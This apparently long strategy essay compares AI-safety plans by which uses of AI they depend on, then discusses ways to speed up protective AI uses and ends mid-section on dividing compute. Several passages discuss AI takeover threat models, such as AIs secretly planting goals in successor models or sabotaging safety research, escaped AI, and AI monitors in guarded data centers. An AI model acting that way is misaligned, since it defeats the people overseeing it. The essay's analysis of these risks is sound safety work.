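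The test has to separate AI labor from human effort in the same category. Suppose two countries cap the size of training runs and send human inspectors to enforce the cap. Their plan depends on restraint but doesn't need AI to provide any of it, even though an AI inspector would help.

The test measures whether a plan depends on a use, not how valuable that use is. Seat belts are worth having even though a car can reach its destination without them. The test can also overlook backups. If a company could get enough time from either a treaty or a long lead, its plan would survive losing either one but not both.

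### What AI companies have planned

OpenAI's "superalignment" plan of July 2023 is the simplest case, because it depended almost entirely on automated alignment research. The company meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a great deal of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. The plan also required some risk evaluation by AI, since OpenAI intended to check whether its training methods had worked by having AI search other models for bad behavior and its internal causes. It gave AI no role in restraint, defense or advice, but its goal was only to solve the technical problem within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

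*The Checklist* (2024) is Sam Bowman's personal account of what a company like Anthropic, where he is an alignment researcher, would have to do. The middle chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", covers the period when AI can do much of the research, and depends on automated alignment research as heavily as OpenAI's plan did. The last chapter contains no tasks for the company, because Bowman hopes governments and other institutions will be making the big decisions by then. His plan therefore requires competent institutions but doesn't rely on AI to make them competent.

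Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical safety has two lines of defense against misaligned AI. The first is to train models well, partly by having AI help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to limit the damage from a model that is misaligned anyway, through monitoring and restricted access. If AI couldn't help with oversight, the first line would fail for any model whose work people can't follow, and people could monitor only a small part of what the models do. Google DeepMind set aside dangers from competition between many companies and countries, so restraint and better institutions fall outside its approach.

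Newer company statements mention more of the categories, but none is a complete plan. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* of November 2025 calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" similar to the cybersecurity industry, and suggests that empirical safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down. OpenAI has since admitted that safety work may not keep pace with capabilities. This implies that automated alignment research is no longer enough for OpenAI's goal and that some restraint may be necessary. But its chief scientist has asked companies and lawmakers, rather than AI, to provide that restraint.

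Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies on AI mostly for evaluation. Without AI to run audits and monitor the agents inside the company, Anthropic would have far less evidence that its models are safe. Ending Project Glasswing would not affect most of that evidence, which concerns Anthropic's own models and not the world's software. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for reviews of safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. People can do those reviews without AI, though AI could help.

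### A careful company with a few months' lead

The letters in "Plan A" and "Plan C" refer to how much political will a plan needs. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a Plan A with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, the case with the least political will.

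The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is written for Plan C, with a slightly wider range of one to twelve months. It assumes that the company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months but still lean toward pressing ahead. Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen concede that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice. The roadmap has four phases:

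1. **Preparation** lasts until AI triples the speed of AI research labor. Until then, models are too weak to be a major existential danger or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when models are both very useful and capable enough to cause serious harm if they are scheming. The company keeps them under control and gets as much safety work out of them as it can.
3. **The pause** begins once models are able enough to take over the management of AI development, if only people could trust them with it. The company stops raising their general ability and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy.
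4. **Post-handoff** begins when the AIs take over that management.

The company pauses late because its AIs are more useful by then. By Greenblatt's formula, a six-month pause would yield about 12 months' worth of ordinary safety research if AI had tripled the speed of AI research labor by then, and about 30 months' worth if AI had multiplied that speed by fifteen. An earlier slowdown makes more sense if rivals progress mainly by stealing the company's models, because they would slow down too and the company would lose little of its lead.

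The roadmap fails immediately without AI labor for alignment research, because a short pause would give the company only a few months of human research. The roadmap also requires AI labor for risk evaluation, because the company decides whether to hand over by testing how its AIs behave, and building good tests may be most of the work.

The third requirement is AI with good judgment. After the handoff, AIs will design their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. In other plans AI advises the people who decide, but here it replaces them. The company therefore needs an AI wise enough to make those decisions, though it can manage without wiser institutions.

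In the roadmap, "buying time" means using AI labor to get more time for safety work. Demonstrations of danger make governments more willing to wait, and verification technology and services that keep a deal stable reduce the downsides of waiting. AI can also gain time directly by developing weapons, helping to stop powerful models from spreading, or earning money to spend on these efforts.

By the removal test, this work is helpful but not required, because the company starts with some lead whether or not AI can extend it. The company must also be willing to use that lead for safety, but people make that decision. The extra time could still be very valuable. If the pause comes when safety research is going about five times as fast as usual, one more month adds about five months' worth of research at the usual pace. Success could also move the world from Plan C toward Plan B or A. However,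 AI may not help much with the most direct methods until late in the second phase, when little time remains.

Defense ranks lower still, partly because the time before the handoff is short. Defenses that stop today's attackers also might not stop the substantially superhuman AI that follows, if it turned out to be hostile. The roadmap's ranking of threats favors other work too. The two worst threats are AIs that secretly plant their own goals in future models and AIs that sabotage safety research, both inside the company. An AI that gains political influence is third, and one that escapes is fourth. Patching the world's software would help against an escaped AI, but it wouldn't keep an AI from planting its goals in a successor.

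Plans with more time can make more use of defenses, because people can finish installing them while AI is still near human level. The roadmap recommends that companies use AI for the improvements that require the fewest resources, and it treats securing their own models as essential. This security protects a company's lead, but it does not make the outside world harder to attack.

### Plan A: a slowdown of about ten years

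*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, so it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The US government makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the plan's four principles. Countries would buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions. Developers would publish their research, including how they train their models. AI would spread to many companies and countries, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead. Progress would stay reversible, so that if the deal collapses, it doesn't start a faster race than the one the deal stopped.

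To make progress reversible, each country builds its new data centers where its rival can easily destroy them. In the story, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AI about as able as the best human experts and use vast numbers of these systems for alignment research. The AIs don't have to be fully trustworthy at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, they work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. Their first task is to make themselves reliable enough for people to trust the rest of their research.

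Without that research, the plan doesn't reach its goal on schedule. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might plausibly solve the problem in a few years. If they don't solve it, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, but its writers doubt the deal would last, because treaties break down, hidden projects advance, and better technology eventually lets small groups train dangerous models.

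Restraint is just as necessary, but people provide most of it. Diplomats negotiate the deal, inspectors visit the data centers, and companies adapt equipment that engineers could have ready in a year or two. AI could speed up this work. The story also needs AI monitors, because no human staff could watch millions or billions of AI researchers.

Risk evaluation depends on both people and AI. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher explains that evaluators today must justify each question to a company in advance, wait for an official reply, and keep that reply within a small group until the company has decided what to redact. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Under Plan A, outsiders could see the training code and run their own experiments. That would help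 human scientists even if AI did none of the evaluating, but they would still need AI to test whether the guarded data centers can hold so many systems.

AI advice is the hardest category to classify. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s and the economy is doubling every year, yet governments have to keep making sensible decisions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the political will for this comes largely from AI forecasters that voters and politicians trust. Without them, the alignment research could continue, but something else would have to sustain the deal for ten years. In several of the plan's imagined failures, the monitoring works but officials approve a dangerous design because they are too deferential to the companies or too sure of their own success. Good advice might prevent this if the officials listened to it. The plan therefore requires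 more competent government and relies on AI to provide part of that competence.

Defense is welcome but not required in AI 2040 Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes passages that recommend "substantial defense against bioweapons" but strongly prefer prevention. That is one reason the plan keeps frontier models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, since terrorists could easily strip the safeguards from a model whose weights were public.

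This ranking depends on keeping the weights secret, because defense would become a requirement if the countries dropped the ban on public weights. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's writers says it would still work reasonably well without the ban. In another reply, a member of the team accepts that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but suggests that the story's defensive measures might prevent the worst of them for long enough.

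### Would Plan A work?

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect Plan A to be easy. According to 80,000 Hours, its writers put the chance that the world adopts something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if the world did. He said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that the audience probably won't listen, but "we think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good."

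*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Davidson, 2026) makes the most specific criticism. Plan A limits AI software but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as before the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast and would take less than a day. One commenter replied that some experiments need a week to produce a result however many chips are available, which makes the one-day figure hard to believe. But even a few months would leave governments much less time to react than a year would.

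The plan's answer to this danger, already considered before Davidson published, is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that the threat is credible. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to detect this and destroy the American data centers very quickly, knowing it would lose its own. A delay of even a few days could let the intelligence explosion finish. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Since these would make up most of the economy by then, a Chinese leader might well hesitate.

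Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centers without human approval. That would change the result of the removal test, because the plan would then require AI for restraint. It would also require trusting AI with weapons. He also suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race, but software leaks more easily to hidden projects, and improving it might produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. He leans toward starting this way but isn't sure it is safer.

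*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that Plan A is incomplete because it explains how countries would see each other's research and destroy each other's chips, but not how they would settle a dispute about which research to ban. In one of the plan's scenes, countries ban a training method because most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic doubts that either government would leave its economy vulnerable to a rival on such terms. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated adding more structure, would welcome a better proposal, and still thinks a loose arrangement is better than none.

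The reply is reasonable as a comparison with today, but it doesn't address another point in the same critique. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows when missiles are in the air. A dangerous training run gives no such signal, and experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous. So Plan A's threats can only be as reliable as its risk evaluation, which makes that category even more important than the story suggests.

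Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to having a grand plan. He thinks societies should mostly muddle through by trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons, and he fears that governments would abuse Plan A's monitoring equipment. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already look inside data centers and take control of companies, while Plan A would let the public and other countries see the same things. It also argues that ten years allow far more trial and error than a race does. The second argument is stronger, because a government that already has these powers may still use them more often once the equipment is in every data center.

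Other critics doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that these critics should oppose the plan if they are right, since its costs would then be enormous and its benefits small. Some commenters he quotes question whether a deal is possible, because China might accept equality with the United States but not a permanent second place, and the United States might insist on staying ahead. *Plan A* predicts that China will want a deal because it would otherwise keep falling behind. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow down too.

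Nate Soares of MIRI calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's best chance is to produce evidence so alarming that leaders stop development altogether. The writers call a complete stop "Plan S". They would prefer Plan S if they thought that a deal could last and that stronger AI would either help little with safety or bring more danger than help.

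### Plans that rely on stopping

In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US national project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide.
- **Light touch:** governments leave companies largely alone, as they do now.
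- **Threat of sabotage:** countries slow one another down by threatening to attack each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher favor the halt and consider the other three unacceptably dangerous. The halt is also the only one of the four designed to succeed without further help from AI. A light touch leaves safety to the companies, whose plans depend on automated alignment research. The national project would presumably depend on that research too, since it aims to build systems that people don't yet know how to align. It would also require AI for restraint, because the government would rely on its superior AI to keep other countries from catching up.

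MIRI's researchers have also drafted a treaty for the halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that makes AI more dangerous, until people can develop AI safely. Countries would track chips and check how their owners use them. People could still use today's safe AI to help design inspection equipment or search records for hidden chips, but the treaty would work without that help if human inspectors were good enough. MIRI's researchers acknowledge serious drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead, and the chance that inspections will reveal secrets.

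The treaty therefore relies entirely on governments and doesn't need AI to solve anything, whereas the superalignment plan relied on AI to solve the technical problem and hardly at all on restraint by governments. A halt avoids that plan's weakest point, which is sabotage by an AI doing the research, but it fails if a major power refuses to join or secretly leaves.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another form of restraint, "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. Unlike Plan A's version, this needs no agreement, but it does require good intelligence about what rivals are building. AI could help gather that intelligence, though spies and hackers already do such work.

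This is the only plan in which some defensive work would be harmful. If AI made every data center impossible to hack, countries would have to either give up their threat to disable them or carry it out with missiles. Defenses against terrorists don't cause this problem, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

### How the requirements change with time and political will

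The table shows what each plan needs from AI. "Required" means the plan would probably miss its goal without AI labor in that category, and "welcome" means such labor would help. "Not required" means the plan gives AI no important part there, even if it needs people to do the work. Some entries are inferences, because few of these plans discuss every category.

| Plan | Time or political will | Alignment research | Risk evaluation | Restraint | Defense | Better decisions |
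|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's superalignment plan (2023) | One company, four years | Required | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| *The Checklist* (2024) | One company | Required | Welcome | Not required | Welcome | Not required |
| Google DeepMind's approach (2025) | One company | Required, at least for oversight | Welcome | Not required | Not required | Not required |
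| AI 2040 roadmap (Plan C) | A lead of 1 to 12 months | Required | Required | Welcome | Welcome | Required: AI takes over the decisions |
| US national project | One determined government | Required | Welcome | Required | Welcome | Welcome |
| Plan A | A deal lasting about ten years | Required | Required | Welcome | Welcome | Partly required |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals willing to attack | Not required | Welcome | Welcome | Welcome against terrorists, harmful for data centers | Not required |
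| Plan S and MIRI's treaty | A global halt | Not required | Welcome | Welcome | Welcome | Not required |

Every plan that builds superintelligence within a few years or decades requires AI for alignment research. Plans with less time also depend more on the AI's judgment. Voters and officials in Plan A can spend years comparing AI advisers from several countries, while one company in Plan C has months to decide whether to let its own AI take charge.

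When rivals agree to restraint, people can do most of the work, and AI only makes it cheaper or more reliable. AI becomes essential when one country tries to restrain the others without their consent, or when nobody trusts human leaders to carry out a threat. These are also the most dangerous uses to get wrong, because the AI might need access to weapons.

Defense is the use that plans most often recommend without depending on it. The roadmap and Plan A both recommend it, and OpenAI similarly calls for a resilience ecosystem, but by their own accounts none of these plans would fail if AI did no defensive work. This is usually because they aim to survive superintelligence, and few people expect software patches and masks to stop a hostile one. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports defense for a different reason. He doesn't know whether superintelligence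 is coming soon, and he argues that secure software and protection against pandemics are worth having either way. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks they won't be enough if superintelligence does come. Both can be right, because defense may be very valuable if no plan fully succeeds.

The removal test also assumes a fixed level of political will for each plan, so it undervalues work that could change that level. Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so shifting five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.05 × (75 − 7) = 3.4 percentage points. A convincing demonstration of danger, or a monitor that made a treaty seem practical, might cause part of such a shift. No plan here would fail without this AI labor, but it could affect which plans the world is able to try.

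## How can protective uses be brought forward?

Differential acceleration means bringing protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. This matters because protective uses of AI have deadlines. A monitoring system that makes a treaty look practical can change what governments are willing to try, but only if engineers finish it while the governments are still deciding. Similarly, a defense is not much use if it arrives a year after the attack.

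### Changing the order of inventions

The idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but not for tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, because a single breach could be fatal. However, people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered a technology neutral if it helps attack and defense equally, unless a responsible country develops it.

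Bostrom also put superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could advise on policy and help build defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Many people who work on AI safety now consider superintelligence the greater danger, so the same principle leads them to want it developed later. Anyone who applies the principle has to decide which technology is more dangerous.

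Vitalik Buterin took up the idea in 2023 in "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). He called his version "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong without each part of the name. Without the focus on defense, the world constantly risks catastrophe, or somebody taking permanent power by offering protection. Without decentralization, the people in charge of the defenses may become the danger. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. His 2023 essay had already inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for new companies, according to 80,000 Hours.

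The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. Its members argued that building defenses would be a fine plan if strong AI were half a century away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, so people would also have to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin proposed in response legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed off each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own military. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. People would have to use the extra time to build defenses.

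Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to particular uses of AI, and concentrate on speeding up beneficial ones rather than delaying harmful ones. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons. Speeding up is easier, because anyone can start building a useful tool without permission, whereas if one investor gives up a profitable technology, another will often fund it. It is also more cooperative, since hardly anyone objects to a beneficial tool, while a campaign for delay provokes opposition. In their main paper for Forethought, they suggest that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on speeding up beneficial uses, and that more than half might reasonably do so later.

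### What a few months can change

Suppose a dangerous ability arrives in month 20 and its countermeasure in month 23. Speeding up the countermeasure by four months would bring it forward to month 19, one month before the dangerous ability. A smaller speed-up can still help by shortening the unprotected period. If each unprotected month carries an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, a three-month gap carries a risk of about 14%, and a two-month speed-up reduces that to 5%.

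Nobody knows these dates in advance. Suppose the dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive at any time between month 12 and month 30. In 22% of cases, it arrives between months 19 and 23, and the four-month speed-up means the countermeasure is ready before the danger instead of after it. In another 39%, the danger arrives before month 19, and the speed-up shortens the time without a countermeasure by four months. In the remaining 39%, the danger arrives after month 23, when the countermeasure would have been ready anyway.

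A countermeasure also has to be in use by the time the danger arrives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that the order in which abilities are developed isn't all that matters, because people still need time to build other systems on top of the protective one. If installation takes three months, a countermeasure invented in month 19 protects people only from month 22, two months after the danger arrives. That gap is much shorter than the six months they would have faced without the speed-up, but closing it would also require faster installation.

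Delays do more harm when AI is improving quickly. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a protective tool that runs on a four-month-old model may handle tasks less than half as long as an attacker's newest model can.

Any head start will probably fade as other developers catch up, but it can still be decisive if it coincides with the dangerous period. It may last longer if the early version attracts users or produces data that help improve the next one.

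### Four levers

Forethought describes four ways to speed up a particular use of AI. Better learning algorithms aren't among them, because they improve nearly every use at once.

One way to bring protective uses forward is to provide data for them, including ways to score a model's work. The best-known success is the Protein Data Bank, a free public collection of protein structures. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets*, it made possible AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protective equivalent would be a large collection of genetic sequences from places where a new disease might first appear. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) includes Simon Grimm's proposal to generate the data AI needs to detect outbreaks reliably. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting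 examples of known mistakes to train AI that helps people avoid big errors.

Benchmarks matter for the same reason. If a computer can score a negotiation by how much both sides gained, a model can practice millions of times without a human judge. But practice on one benchmark may also improve the model's other abilities, including dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer benchmarks that mostly improve performance on the task itself.

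Scaffolding is software built around a model, such as a program that breaks a job into steps, runs searches and checks the results. Much of the design of the best system on ForecastBench is scaffolding, which splits questions and combines several models' forecasts. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has published the architecture of its "Defense Factory", in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for people to review. Other defenders can adapt this architecture without training their own model. The next generation of models may make such software obsolete, but it is worth building if it helps during a critical year.

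Computing power matters more as AI takes over research, because managers can then change their priorities by moving chips between projects. It also matters after a tool is built, since a model that spends longer on a problem often gives a better answer. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits for its models, along with technical help. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that state and utility teams used the support to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running.

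The remaining way to bring protective uses forward is to remove barriers outside the AI itself. A tool may have a confusing interface, its intended users may not trust it, or it may depend on another invention. The AI treaty inspector, for example, needs a sealed computing environment before either country would let it read anything. OpenAI's partners have put its security models into more than 35 products and services. Many of these fit into tools that companies' security teams already use, so the teams don't have to learn a new system.

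Efforts to bring a protective use forward achieve little if they don't address what is holding it back. For example, open-source maintainers already receive flaw reports much faster than they can release patches, so a better flaw-finding model would mostly add to the backlog. Funding maintainers' time, or AI that writes patches they can trust, would help more.

### Paying for results or paying for work

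A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid its three best teams $8.5 million in August 2025. The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so the contest provided a benchmark. It also encouraged scaffolding, because the teams competed by building systems around AI models. The teams patched a much larger share of the flaws than in the semifinal a year earlier, though better models may explain part of the improvement. A prize needs a result that judges can measure, so it is a poor way to improve advice to ministers.

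Grants suit work that is harder to specify, and can pay for any of the four levers. The largest recent promises come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Beaty (2026) reported in March that it had pledged $1 billion in grants (*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Later in the year, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million for "AI resilience". The program covers biological defense, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In biology, it favors measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The foundation also expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and medical research over a longer period.

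It is too early to tell whether these grants bring protective uses forward. The program aims to support independent institutions that evaluate AI models, but their money would come from the nonprofit that controls one of the leading developers. Several funders with different interests would make it easier for an evaluator to publish an unwelcome result.

Governments fund such work too. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million and offers research grants and computing credits. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA have announced AI Forge, a research program for AI that is more reliable in high-stakes settings, more secure, and easier for its operators to understand. Both programs have broader aims than the uses discussed here, but more reliable AI would help with nearly all of these uses.

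Funders also need projects worth funding. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American research organization, published 16 proposals, including Grimm's, in a collection called *The Launch Sequence*. In January 2026 it opened a rolling call for more, offering $10,000 for each published proposal and $1,000 for a successful referral. Another 16 proposals would cost $160,000 in author payments, about 0.1% of the resilience grants that Zaremba describes. Good plans are cheap compared with the work of carrying them out, which is still needed before they protect anyone.

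Buterin worries that grant-makers overlook the unglamorous projects that others depend on, such as a small piece of software maintained by one volunteer. When the public helps to choose, visible projects attract the most support, and when a few experts choose, their friends have an advantage. His proposed solution, "deep funding", uses AI to extend human judgment:

1. Organizers draw a map of which projects contributed to which others.
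2. Human jurors compare small random samples, for example whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much.
3. Competing AI models estimate all the contributions on the map.
4. The organizers combine the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers, and divide the money accordingly.

Jurors only have to make small comparisons, which people handle better than huge ones. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding could direct money to neglected software libraries, but the result depends on the map, and a project that the organizers leave out gets nothing.

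A government can create demand for a product by guaranteeing to buy a certain amount at a certain price if somebody makes a version that meets its standard. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to such a guarantee for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Purchase guarantees would suit germ-killing lamps, masks and treaty-monitoring equipment, which few customers want before a crisis. Manufacturers could then build factories early without depending on a crisis for sales. Guarantees suit AI software less well, because a buyer that fixes the standard today may have to pay next year for something obsolete.

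### Early access as policy

Developers can give defenders a model before attackers have an equally good one, even when the technology itself arrives at the same time for everyone. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this for software companies. OpenAI's $1 billion program for groups such as water utilities and small banks also provides subsidized access, training and technical support. OpenAI wants these groups to use the subsidized access within six months of September 2026. Its wider Daybreak program already had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces when it announced the $1 billion program.

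Most of the $1 billion is access to products whose prices OpenAI sets, so the cost to the company may be lower. The protection it provides depends on what recipients can do with it. Critical services have long lacked staff and time as well as money, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Free access solves only the money problem, and a utility with one overworked technician may not have time to use it. OpenAI therefore also has a training pilot with an organization that shares security information among state and local bodies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* noted that the company had not said how many would take part at first.

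OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* applies the same approach to biology. In May 2026, the company extended access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners. A head start may help less in biology than in software, because defenders would still need to manufacture whatever they designed.

Companies currently decide who counts as a defender and how long the head start lasts. A government could require developers to give approved defenders a fixed period of access before each public release. That would stop a company from shortening the period to beat a competitor, but it would also delay useful products, and officials would have to choose the defenders. Both arrangements fit poorly with Buterin's wish for defenses that don't depend on trusting a central authority.

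### Buying faster and making someone pay

Procurement reform can shorten delays outside AI development. If the countermeasure in the earlier example is ready in month 19 but a US agency must start a new budget request, the 18-month planning cycle might delay the purchase until after month 37, and the four-month speed-up would hardly matter. Agencies could avoid much of the wait by setting aside money for a type of tool before choosing a product and by agreeing on security tests in advance, though they would have to accept that some purchases will fail.

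Liability can create demand for protective tools without a government having to choose which ones. Buterin considers making users, AI developers or the companies that offer AI services pay for harm. More unusually, he suggests that owners of equipment could also be made to pay if an AI hacks or otherwise takes over that equipment in the course of causing a catastrophe. A laboratory with a 1% yearly chance of owing $10 million would then have a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on better security.

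Liability creates a weaker incentive for the worst disasters. If a disaster caused $10 billion in damage and the laboratory could pay only $10 million, it would bear only a thousandth of the loss. Liability also does little to restrain militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He warns against applying liability everywhere, since fear of lawsuits can drive out small innovators.

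Buterin still prefers liability to detailed rules, which go out of date. For example, SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also sees liability for false advertising, which Taiwan has experimented with, as a way to encourage defenses against manipulation.

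### Will the market build them anyway?

If protective tools are valuable, companies may build them without help, and a funder's money may only replace theirs. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to move an important use of AI forward by decades. The most profitable or fashionable uses might arrive only weeks or a few months sooner. But markets can take a year or two to respond to a new opportunity, and they respond poorly where the benefits go to people who don't pay. The OpenAI Foundation gives the same reason for funding more than $125 million of public health data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that no single institution may have enough incentive to create a dataset that would benefit everyone.

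The objection therefore applies much more to some uses than others. Banks will buy fraud detection, and companies will pay for good business forecasts. But AI for treaty inspection has almost no customers until there is a treaty, and an early-warning network for new diseases also helps people far from the city that pays for it. Funders can do more by concentrating on uses like these last two.

Progress in AI can also make early work pointless. Deep learning replaced earlier translation software, and future models may quickly write scaffolding that takes careful work to build today. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend aiming at near-term needs or investing in longer-lasting resources, such as good datasets. They also favor work that AI will be slow to automate, including biological experiments and tasks that need people's participation.

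### Does it speed up dangerous AI too?

A protective project may bring more powerful AI closer by attracting investment or discovering methods that others can use. Suppose the project that speeds up the countermeasure by four months also brings the dangerous ability one month closer, so that both arrive in month 19. The gap shrinks by three months, but everyone working on other protections, including diplomats and safety researchers, has one month less to work.

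The size of this side effect depends on the project. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect it to be very small for negotiation tools, which have little to do with building stronger models. Such tools might add to the excitement about AI, but they would also draw some talented people away from more general AI research. Automating research in one field is riskier because the methods may also help automate AI research. For these projects, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against everything people could have done in the lost time.

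That comparison is hard to make before a project starts, and people who want to build a tool have reason to underestimate its side effects. A funder can still prefer projects with little overlap, for example by funding wastewater sampling rather than a general-purpose research agent. It can also keep the most transferable methods private, though this makes them less useful to other defenders.

### Can attackers use the same tools?

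Some protective tools can also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws can be used to exploit them as well as fix them, and an attacker could test messages on a manipulation detector until some get past it. By Bostrom's standard, a tool that helps both sides equally is neutral, so speeding it up improves security only if defenders get it first or use it better.

Buterin proposes choosing technologies that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. Air filters, masks and proofs that software is correct mostly fit this description. An attacker gains almost nothing by owning an air filter, for example, so its developers don't have to choose between restricting access and releasing it to everyone. For tools that don't fit, developers who restrict access have to decide whom to trust. Releasing the tool to everyone lets more defenders use it but gives up their head start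 over attackers.

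## How should scarce AI labor and computing power be divided?

Once AI does much of the research, a company can speed up a protective use by giving it more AI labor. But agents testing a treaty monitor can't run alignment experiments at the same time, and both jobs compete with building stronger models and serving customers.

### Why labor is scarce when copies are cheap

Copying a model takes almost no resources, but every running copy needs chips. If each copy uses ten chips, a thousand copies need 10,000, and the experiments they design need more.

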